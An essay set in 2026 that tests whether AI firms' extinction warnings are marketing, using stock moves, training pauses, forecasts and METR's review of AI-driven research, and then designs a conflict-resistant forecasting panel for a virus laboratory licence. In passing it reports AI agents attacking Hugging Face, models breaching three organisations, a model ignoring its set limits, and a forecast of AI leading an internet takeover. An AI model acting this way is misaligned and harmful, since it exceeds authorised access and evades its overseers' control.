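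Critics often argue that AI companies warn of catastrophe to sell their products. Versions of this argument appear in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Marx's *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), and the communication scholar Serazio's *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). The argument has five steps once the version about regulation is added.

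1. If AI could kill everyone, it must be extremely powerful.
2. Investors and customers pay more for powerful technology, and frightened lawmakers write rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot.
3. AI companies therefore gain when people believe the warnings.
4. They issue the warnings because of that gain.
5. The warnings are therefore no reason to fear AI.

Serazio links danger to power by remarking that a technology able to end civilisation could surely manage someone's work emails. But some products are dangerous because they work badly. Another TechCrunch editor said that the year's incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, made it look as if companies did not fully control their models. A bank choosing software would be unlikely to find that attractive.

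The evidence about investors is mixed. *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) reported that talk of an apocalypse had not put them off. On November 30, when Amodei published an essay calling for legal limits on the pace of AI development, Anthropic's shares rose 15.86%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). But they had already risen about 11% in the previous session, and index funds had to buy them because MSCI was adding the company to its indexes. 中财网's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) partly credits the essay, but adds that several Wall Street banks had just recommended the stock. The price rise is consistent with investors ignoring the warnings, whereas the marketing argument depends on the warnings attracting investors.

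If predicting extinction helped sell software, more companies would do it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving soon. Established companies may need the publicity less than a start-up that must raise billions, but Sam Altman of OpenAI sounded less alarmed as his company grew. In 2015 he said superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and in 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct.

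If Anthropic's warnings were mainly a sales pitch, they should be prominent in its prospectus, the document in which it offered its shares to investors. Anthropic does warn there of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The section on risks runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). But that of Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, runs to 50,400, and a specialist quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* says that long lists of risks are common. Companies write them partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The blogger thezvi, who thinks the danger is very great, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly in the prospectus and plays it down. If he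 is right, Anthropic's managers or lawyers did not expect fear of extinction to sell shares.

The claim about regulation is stronger. Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, that such rules would let the leading companies shut others out. Fixed costs do favour large companies. A compliance cost of $50 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion and all the revenue of one that earns $50 million. However, the rules would apply only to companies at the frontier, so a small company would not pay until it got there.

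A waiting period also affects frontier companies unequally. If every American company waits equally long, their order stays roughly the same, which suits whoever is ahead. A company losing ground may want everyone to slow down while it recovers, and thezvi reports that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. But Chinese companies might not wait at all, and Amodei estimates that American companies lead them by no more than six to 12 months in most cases. Anthropic could gain or lose from its own proposal, depending on what its rivals do.

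Even if the companies clearly gained from their warnings, that would not show that they issue them for that reason. Many of the warnings are older than the companies, so they could not have been meant to protect the value of the companies' shares. Astral Codex Ten cites an October 2013 debate in which Amodei, who did not then work in technology, discussed the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. Musk said in 2014, before he had any AI business, that "we are summoning the demon", and Altman's 2015 warning came ten months before he started OpenAI.

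People without shares give the same warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. After Anthropic's listing, he said in Channel 4 News' *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* that there was a "significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity. Yoshua Bengio, the third winner, gives similar warnings, as do many of the academics in AI Impacts' surveys. But the line between insiders and outsiders is not always clear. Astral Codex Ten says neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, although it also says Hinton resigned from Google. It lists Paul Christiano among those who left OpenAI to work on safety, but he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

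Astral Codex Ten goes too far in concluding that the marketing stories are "clearly false". The old warnings are good evidence that the founders were sincere in 2013 or 2015, but a sincere person can still repeat a warning more loudly when it has become useful. Sincere belief may also have led these people to start AI companies, which would make them a group selected for that belief. Amodei's fears in 2013 are also weak evidence about the models of 2026.

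The last step of the argument follows only if the companies would issue the same warnings no matter how safe AI was. Even then, the warnings would not be evidence that AI is safe. Serazio accepts that the danger can be real even when talking about it helps sales.

### What the pauses cost

Companies can make their warnings more credible by giving something up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei disclosed in his November 30 essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That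 Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, though smaller-scale research continued, which makes up for some of the loss. Anthropic has also held back the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, and moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work.

OpenAI also stopped some work. Axios reported that it paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer, and Reuters reported in September that it had shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it.

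Critics reply that companies took these steps after incidents and under public pressure. OpenAI's summer pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei wrote that no actual or suspected incident had prompted Anthropic's delay, but the company had disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations. Coxon's resignation had since made headlines. Voters had also rejected AI data centres in the November elections, according to The New Republic's *Is the Anthropic IPO Really the Last Act of a Desperate Class?*

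A pause in training is weaker evidence that a company's leaders sincerely fear a catastrophe if it follows an embarrassing attack. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the leaders do or do not fear one, and that leaders who do are 60% likely to pause. If nothing has gone wrong, leaders who do not might be only 10% likely to pause, so a pause should raise the reader's belief in their sincerity to 86%. After an attack, leaders who care only about lawsuits and customers might be 40% likely to pause, so a pause should raise that belief only to 60%. OpenAI's pause is closer to the case with the attack. Anthropic's delay is somewhere between the two, and a reader who does not trust Amodei's account will put it closer to OpenAI's.

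Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's delay happened, because only the company knows the original date and will decide when the work is good enough. It adds that Anthropic kept releasing products, with new models on September 22 and November 9, but it accepts that something was delayed. Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had put off training a new model for more than a month. A false statement in the prospectus carries legal risk, so the prospectus is better evidence of the delay than the essay. The October disclosure also means that the delay was not news to investors on November 30.

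Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The blogger thezvi agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that it sometimes has, but says that at other times it has not, or had little choice. A full list of the occasions when safety and revenue conflicted would be better evidence than a list of the sacrifices alone, but only Anthropic could compile it.

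Costs can show that people believe what they say, but not that they are right. A company's managers may delay a model at great expense because of a danger that does not exist.

### Predictions that have come due

Some leaders have given dates, which makes it possible to check them. The table includes a forecast by the independent researcher Ryan Greenblatt, cited by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and an assessment that Anthropic published in August 2026, described by Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

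| Who and when | Prediction or assessment | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, November 2023 | AI able to reason in two to three years | About a year later, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason step by step |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code within three to six months | In May 2026, AI wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own systems |
| Altman, October 2025 | An automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 | OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had one, by its own measurements |
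| Greenblatt, for 2026 | AI speeds up AI research by 1.15 to 1.3 times | An outside review in November put Anthropic's pace at about double |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Its models had not reached the point of doubling the pace of progress | It declared the threshold met on November 10 |
| Amodei, September 2026 | AI capable of leading an internet takeover within six to 12 months | Due between March and September 2027 |
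| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Open |

Amodei's prediction about code was too early, probably by at least eight months even at his own company. Huang's prediction was too cautious, although "reasoning" is vague enough to make that debatable. Greenblatt's was probably also too cautious, but the review gave a range of 1.3 to 3, and 1.3 was also the top of his range. Not all of these errors favored the forecaster's interest. Nvidia gains when people expect rapid progress, yet Huang expected progress later than it came.

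A list this short cannot show how well calibrated anyone is, and people remember striking predictions more readily than dull ones. OpenAI itself judged whether it had met Altman's target, and according to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention. Amodei's prediction for 2027 may be impossible to score, because if no swarm takes over the internet, he can say that AI was capable of it and that safeguards worked. A reader who wants to hold him to the prediction should ask now which test in a sealed copy of a network would count as showing that capability.

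### Figures that companies produce about themselves

Outsiders know little about how fast AI is improving inside the companies, so they rely on figures the companies publish. In an index of research automation published in September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, under human supervision. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings.

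A generous rater could inflate such a figure. If Claude led 10% of the work and the rater wrongly gave it credit for 18% of the rest, the index would be 26%. But a rater with that error rate would have reported about 18% in February even if Claude had led nothing, and the February figure was lower. Generous rating can therefore explain the rise only if Anthropic changed the rater or the work became harder to judge.

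The meaning of the 26% is more doubtful. Suppose the index counted tasks, and that in February people led 99 tasks and Claude led one. If Claude then took on 34 tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, its share would rise to 35 out of 134, or 26%, while people still led 99. To interpret the index, a reader needs to know whether it weights tasks by time or importance, and whether Claude replaced human work or added to it.

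Staff surveys are even weaker evidence, because people are bad at judging how much a tool speeds them up. In informal polls at Anthropic in October, employees who used its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are far better, but nothing suggests that people have become better at judging their own speed. The forum user wunan cited that experiment to doubt an earlier survey, in which Anthropic's heavy users gave a median answer of only two times.

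Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, it would not mean that the company progressed 12 times as fast. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it 12 times faster, a project that took 100 days now takes 50 + 50 ÷ 12, or about 54 days, so the researcher is less than twice as fast overall.

Outside checks are better evidence. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They measured progress partly with an Anthropic-designed index of benchmark scores, and compared the year since October 2025 with the period before. The table gives estimates from the assessment, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

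| Measure | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall estimate | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic's benchmark index, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier published figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| Range across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

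METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. It also warned that the benchmarks may overstate real progress because they cover tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. These measurement problems are likely to get worse, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

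The public cannot check most of this work because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This explanation is plausible and would apply equally to evidence of slower progress, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment.

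METR also has a stake, which could lead it to go easy on the companies it reviews. It states in *Featured Research* that it takes no payment for this work, but it needs the companies to grant it access, and they let it use their models for free. Its conduct suggests that it has not gone easy on them. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claims about automated research, and that Anthropic's staff survey was poor evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the same report relied substantially on evidence that was not public. Anthropic gave METR deeper access afterwards.

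It is hard to say which figure Anthropic would have preferred. A company about to sell shares benefits from appearing to make rapid progress. But Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress, and by then the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal, which is expensive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company can meet the threshold by observing such a doubling or by expecting one. Anthropic chose to rely on expectation, and the amended prospectus of November 10, quoted by Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, attributes the decision to "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible,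 and they gave investors a reason to expect rapid progress without conceding that a product already on sale had met the threshold.

Many commentators then cited METR's finding, and a reader could easily count it several times as separate evidence. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast five months earlier and named METR's report as its most important new evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, wrote that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. Cotra thanked four people for their help, including Greenblatt and two members of the AI Futures Project. The project and Cotra both relied on the same data from Anthropic.

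Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance that AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace. The company's own announcement, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, raises his estimate to 27%. Suppose also that METR, having seen the internal data, was 70% likely to report a doubling if there was one and 20% likely if there was not. A METR report of a doubling then raises his estimate to 57%. If he treated four commentaries on that report as four more independent findings of the same strength, his estimate would pass 99%, although he had learned nothing new about Anthropic.

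## Designing a forecasting exercise that interests distort less

Someone who commissions a forecast can prevent some of these distortions instead of correcting for them afterwards. Suppose a health ministry must decide whether to renew the licence of a laboratory that studies dangerous flu viruses, and wants to know the chance that a virus from the laboratory will infect someone outside the building within five years. The ministry has to choose forecasters, word the questions, decide what to reward and find someone to judge the result. Each safeguard against bias will take money or time, or leave the ministry with less knowledge to draw on.

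### Excluding interested experts or balancing them

Excluding everyone who stands to gain or lose from the licence could deprive the ministry of relevant information. If an air filter failed twice last winter, for example, the people who know about it probably work in the laboratory, and a panel of outsiders may never think to ask.

The ministry could instead invite both the laboratory's scientists and its critics, but their biases cancel out only if they are about equal. If the evidence supports 3%, the scientists say 1% and the critics say 5%, the average is right. If the critics say 15%, the average is 8%. Once both sides know that the ministry will take an average, each has a reason to exaggerate. The median is harder to manipulate. If five members say 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and the last of them changes her figure to 50%, the average rises from 3% to 12% but the median stays at 3%. Unfortunately,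 it would also stay there if she had a good reason for the change, such as having seen the broken filter.

Opponents are more useful for the evidence they provide than for their votes. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. In their model, the decision-maker can check any evidence that a party shows. Suppose that, as with the chemical firm, the laboratory's risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5% or 20%, and an inspection report establishes which is correct. If only the laboratory has the report, it can hide a figure of 20% from a trusting official, who will keep assuming the average. If people living nearby also have the report, they will show her a figure of 20%, and the laboratory will show her a figure of 1% or 5%. She then learns the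 true risk in every case without having to interpret anyone's silence.

As Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition, this works if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition alone is generally not enough when the official is unsophisticated or badly informed, and that it matters whether the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. *Strategic Communication Games* reaches a similar result in a two-dimensional model, where all the information is revealed only if the parties have opposing biases. The laboratory and the university that owns it, for example, would both hide a figure of 20%. Even the laboratory and its fiercest critics may share an interest in making its viruses sound important. The neighbours cannot publish a report they have never seen, so the ministry should give an expert of their choice the same access to records as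 the laboratory, although this means trusting one more person with information that could be dangerous if it leaked.

A court combines the two approaches by hearing interested witnesses and leaving the verdict to people with no stake. The ministry can do the same by taking evidence from the laboratory and its critics and having people with no stake make the forecasts. Those forecasters may misunderstand the evidence. If the ministry also funds the laboratory, it has a stake too, so another body should choose the forecasters.

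### When disclosure makes advice worse

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah write in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. The idea is that people who know about an adviser's interest will allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students acting as clients saw each jar briefly from about three feet away and earned more for estimating its value accurately. Other students, the advisers, examined the jar closely and suggested a value. Some advisers earned more if their client was accurate, and others earned more if the client guessed high. In one group where advisers earned more for high guesses, a note under the suggestion told the client so.

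The same researchers ran a similar experiment with 261 people, using the sale prices of four houses. The jars were worth $18.16 on average, and the houses had sold for about $190,000.

| | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jars: adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Jars: adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Jars: client's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
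| Jars: average size of client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Houses: adviser's suggestion | $204,331 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Houses: client's estimate | $202,529 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Houses: client's earnings per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

Advisers exaggerated more when clients knew about the conflict of interest. With the houses, clients who knew took about $26,000 off the advice instead of $11,000, but the advice had risen by $19,000, so their estimates ended up higher (though that difference could be due to chance). Their earnings fell by more than a third. With the jars, disclosure brought clients' average estimate almost exactly to the true value, but only because people tended to underestimate the jars. Individual estimates were further from the true value than without disclosure.

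Most of the exaggeration was shading, meaning that advisers suggested higher values than they privately believed. The researchers also paid advisers for accurate private estimates, and the suggestions for the jars exceeded these by about $7 with disclosure and about $3 without it. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect clients to apply, or they may feel that clients who know about the conflict can look after themselves.

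Disclosure did better in other experiments. Koch and Schmidt found that it reduced bias when clients got feedback and advisers could build a reputation, and Church and Kuang found that it helped when clients could punish bad advice (both reviewed in Cain and Banker, 2020, *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*). Sah found that it helped in medical settings with a strong norm of putting patients first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to identify. For example, Koch and Schmidt told advisers a narrow range that contained the true value, so anyone who suggested a figure outside it had clearly lied.

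Cain was defending his own experiments, but his objection is easy to check against the designs, and it matters a good deal for forecasts of catastrophes. The ministry will get no feedback for years, and nobody can prove that a scientist who says 0.1% is lying. Deck and Tracy (2020), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, argue that compulsory disclosure can worsen the problem and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition will not help much here, because a laboratory applying for one licence has no clients to lose.

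Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people felt obliged to follow advice they distrusted, because rejecting it after a disclosure would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide away from the adviser. The panel should therefore hear the laboratory's scientists and then deliberate without them. Members should also write down a first estimate before hearing any figures from witnesses, since Cain and Banker note that a suggested number influences people even after a clear warning that it is random.

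The ministry still needs to know about conflicts, preferably before it appoints anyone. In a later experiment by Sah and Loewenstein, advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict, and more of them refused when they would have to disclose it. A candidate who has to declare shares in a vaccine company can sell them, or the ministry can choose someone else, although it will lose some good candidates this way.

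### The World Health Organization's flu advisers

Keeping interests secret can raise doubts about advice even when the advice is sound. In June 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a flu pandemic, which activated some governments' contracts to buy vaccine. An emergency committee had advised the declaration. WHO kept all the members' names secret except the chair's, to protect them from outside pressure. A year later the British Medical Journal and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that scientists who had helped write WHO's earlier guidance on pandemic flu had done paid work for companies that made flu drugs and vaccines. WHO had not disclosed these ties. Its director-general, Margaret Chan, denied that commercial interests had influenced her decisions.

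A review committee led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg reported in 2011 that it found no evidence of commercial influence. It also criticised WHO for keeping the names secret and for its weak procedures on conflicts of interest. Chan had convened the committee, so critics had more reason to doubt the finding that suited her than to doubt the criticism.

The death toll does not settle the dispute, because a pandemic can turn out milder than experts feared even if they did not exaggerate the risk. WHO counted about 18,500 confirmed deaths, far fewer than many people had feared, though a 2012 study estimated that the virus had killed around 285,000. If WHO had published the ties in 2009, anyone could have asked whether scientists without such ties gave the same advice. Instead, the ties became public after governments had spent the money, and by then even honest advice looked suspicious.

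### Fixed dates and open ones

The ministry's question has no set date because an infection could happen at any time. This gives forecasters who are impatient for credit a reason to overstate the risk. Hoga and Lehmann consider four remedies and find drawbacks in all of them.

| Remedy | At the laboratory | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pay more for later scores | Raise the payment each year to make up for the wait | The ministry must know how impatient each forecaster is |
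| Fix the date | Ask whether an infection will have happened by 31 December 2031, and pay only then | Forecasters may not care about a distant payment |
| Offer no reward | Pay a flat fee and keep no scores | Forecasters have less reason to work hard, and still want to be seen to be right |
| Correct the forecasts afterwards | Lower each figure by the estimated bias | The ministry must know exactly how forecasters misreport |

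An error in the rate of increase can reverse the bias. If the ministry assumes that a forecaster discounts later rewards by 10% a year, it will pay 1.61 times as much after five years as it would immediately. If he actually discounts them by 5%, a late payment is worth about 26% more to him than an early one, which gives him a reason to understate the risk.

Hoga and Lehmann think that fixing the date is best in most fields because it is simple. The payment date has to be fixed as well as the question's deadline, because if the ministry paid out as soon as an infection occurred, forecasters would still have an incentive to overstate the risk. The ministry can ask for the chance of an infection by the end of each year from 2027 to 2031, and settle each question on the following 1 January, though it will not learn whether forecasters expect an infection early or late in a year. Newspapers could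 also still praise a forecaster the day after an accident, unless the ministry keeps individual forecasts private until the end. The gain may be modest, since the bias did little harm on Metaculus, but fixing the date takes little effort.

The ministry also wants to know how much closing the laboratory would reduce the risk. It might ask forecasters for the chance of an infection if the laboratory closes and the chance if it stays open, but Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reciprocal Scoring* why honest answers to these two questions can mislead. Suppose the ministry will close the laboratory only if inspectors find a serious fault, and there is a 10% chance that they will.

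| | Chance of infection if it stays open | Chance of infection if it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Serious fault | 20% | 4% |
| No serious fault | 1% | 0.2% |

An honest forecaster would put the risk at 4% if the laboratory closes, because closure means that inspectors have found a fault, and at 1% if it stays open. Closure would look four times as dangerous, although it cuts the risk by four-fifths whether or not there is a fault. The remedy is to ask forecasters to assume that the ministry closes the laboratory tomorrow, whatever its condition, and then to assume that it stays open. Honest answers would then be about 0.6% and 2.9%. The ministry can score only one of the two, as with the forecasts for the dam with and without repairs.

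### Rewards when the truth comes too late or never

Karger and colleagues propose rewarding such answers through reciprocal scoring. The organiser divides forecasters with good records into two groups that do not communicate, and asks each forecaster to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully, the best way to match its answer is to research the question too.

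They tested the method in two studies. In the first, they randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, to ordinary scoring against real outcomes, or to a control group with neither. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group. In the second, accurate forecasters estimated how 13 American government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, and the researchers judged that the resulting ranking held up well in hindsight.

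The experiment is good evidence that people will work as hard to predict careful colleagues' forecasts as to predict events. But it could measure accuracy only on questions whose answers could be checked, where forecasters can expect careful colleagues to move towards the truth. The COVID-19 ranking covered questions without clear answers, and the method's inventors judged its success themselves. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends reciprocal scoring for risks to humanity's survival, where forecasters have the least reason to expect their colleagues to move towards the truth.

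Forecasters can also match each other's forecasts without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Once they agree on any of these numbers, nobody gains by changing their answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they can win only by answering 500 million.

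This solution assumes that everyone who works hard will reach the same answer, but people often do not when the event is rare and contested. If careful people can honestly reach either 0.4% or 3% for extinction from AI, as in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a reward for agreement may lead them to choose whichever figure is better known.

Reciprocal scoring also gives forecasters a reason to ignore what only they know. A member who has read an obscure report about the laboratory may believe the risk is 8%. If she expects the other group to say 2%, she will earn the most by saying 2%. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people in the other group has a 10% chance of finding the report, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But a panel with access to dangerous information will be small, and if the other group has six people, the chance that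 they all miss the report is 0.9⁶, or 53%.

Peer prediction is the wider family of methods that score people against one another's answers. One version works as follows. Suppose a laboratory is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and an inspector notices a warning sign in 80% of unsafe laboratories and 20% of safe ones. An inspector who has noticed a sign should put the chance that a colleague will notice one too at

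0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

If he has noticed nothing, the chance is 32%. The organiser turns his report into one of these forecasts and scores it against the colleague's report using the Brier score (lower is better).

| What the inspectors do | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.22 |
| One lies while the other is honest | 0.35 |
| Both always report that they noticed nothing | 0.10 |

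An inspector who expects his colleague to be honest does best by being honest himself. But both would do much better if they agreed to report nothing at every laboratory, which the laboratories would also like. More elaborate methods try to prevent such collusion. Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, and Frank and colleagues found that it made people more honest in online surveys.

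Such methods usually require people to start from the same assumptions. Brown and McCormick (2026) conclude in *Carroll Mechanisms* that self-resolving prediction markets, which settle without waiting for a real outcome, give people an incentive to report truthfully only under that condition. The laboratory's scientists and its critics start from different assumptions.

The ministry can still learn something by asking each forecaster for her own belief and her prediction of the other group's median. If she answers 8% and 2%, she probably knows or assumes something that others do not, and the ministry should ask her what it is. The ministry no longer tries to pay her for her own belief, so it relies on her wish to be honest.

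### Names, judges and bets

Hiding forecasters' names protects them from employers and newspapers, and share analysts became less optimistic when their reports were anonymous. But the WHO dispute shows the problem with hiding who the advisers are. The ministry can publish the names and interests of everyone on the panel without saying who gave which forecast, and keep a private record so that it can score each member later. On a small panel, colleagues may still guess who said 8%, and readers cannot compare a member's forecast with her interests until the ministry reveals who gave which forecast.

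Someone other than the laboratory and the ministry should decide whether the event has happened, using a definition written in advance. The definition itself can also be disputed. In May 2009, a month before declaring the pandemic, WHO removed from its website a description of pandemics that mentioned "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", and critics accused it of lowering the threshold for declaring one. The laboratory panel could count an infection only if two outside laboratories match the virus to the laboratory's stock. Such a strict test prevents arguments but misses some infections. If doctors detect only 60% of infections, a forecaster who puts the true risk at 5% should answer 3%, and the ministry should remember that this forecast understates the true risk.

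People who can cause the event or will hear about it early, including laboratory staff, panel members and judges, should not bet on it, either in prediction markets or by short-selling a company's shares. The ban should also cover witnesses, because someone who supplies false evidence can profit from the reaction. Sempere and Lawsen describe a poll released by Delphi Analytica in July 2017, which showed the singer Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. The price of a contract on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. A political scientist who investigated the poll thought its makers mainly wanted to fool the press, but they could also have made money. A ban is hard to enforce against anonymous accounts.

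Ranking the panel's members against each other would create a similar temptation, since each would gain from the others' mistakes. The ministry would do better to reward each member's own accuracy and pay for explanations that help other members.

### Making opponents agree on a test

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and say beforehand what each result would mean. The psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had reached opposite conclusions about whether people work harder for goals they helped set. In the 1980s they ran joint experiments, with their colleague Edwin Locke as referee, and traced much of the difference to their instructions, because Latham had explained the reasons for the goals he assigned while Erez had only announced hers.

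Forecasts of catastrophe are harder to reconcile. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. Afterwards, the median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% among the worried and 0.12% among the sceptics. The groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring their forecasts closer together, but they expected even the best one to close only about 5% of the gap. When the institute asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the groups were much closer, at 40% and 30%, so they disagreed more about timing than their main forecasts suggested.

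A test can help the ministry even if it barely changes the opponents' estimates. Suppose a scientist puts the laboratory's risk at 0.5%, a critic puts it at 10%, and they agree that outside inspectors will look for accidents that staff failed to report.

| | Scientist | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that inspectors find more than five | 5% | 60% |
| Estimate of the risk if they do | 4% | 12% |
| Estimate of the risk if they do not | 0.3% | 7% |

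The critic and the scientist will still be at least six percentage points apart whatever the inspectors find. But an official who began undecided between them should become 92% confident in the critic's view if the inspectors find more than five accidents, and 70% confident in the scientist's view if they do not. The inspection might delay the licence by months, which would suit whichever side prefers the present arrangement. The ministry should therefore set a deadline for the two sides to agree on an inspection, and decide without one if they miss it.

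### A protocol for the laboratory panel

In this hypothetical case, the ministry funds the laboratory, so it asks the national audit office to run the panel. The office makes the following decisions before anyone makes a forecast.

| Choice | What the audit office does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Draws 12 people at random from a list of risk analysts, virologists and experienced forecasters with no stake in the licence | The judgment of those who know the laboratory best |
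| Witnesses | Gives the laboratory's expert and the neighbours' expert the same records, hears both, and sends them out before the panel deliberates | Some secrecy |
| Interests | Asks candidates about money, careers and public positions before appointing them, and publishes the answers of those it appoints | Some good candidates |
| Questions | Asks for the chance of a confirmed infection by the end of each year to 2031, assuming that the ministry renews the licence tomorrow and then assuming that it refuses | Detail about timing, and any test of the option not taken |
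| First estimates | Collects them in private before the witnesses speak | A little time |
| Rewards | Pays a flat fee, plus a Brier-based bonus on yearly questions about equipment failures, settled on fixed dates | A direct reward for accuracy on the main question |
| Private knowledge | Splits the panel into two groups, and asks each member to predict the other group's median as well as giving her own belief | Extra work, with no reward for either answer |
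| Disagreement | Has the members with the highest and lowest forecasts choose an inspection within a month, and write down how each result would change their figures | Up to three months' delay |
| Combined figure | Reports the median beside all 12 forecasts and the reasons for them | A single number that is easy to quote |
| Names | Publishes the members' names now, and says who gave which forecast in 2032 | Public accountability for five years |
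| Judge | Names two outside laboratories that must both confirm an infection | Infections that nobody detects or can trace |
| Bets | Bans bets and short sales by members, witnesses, judges and laboratory staff | The information their trades would have revealed |
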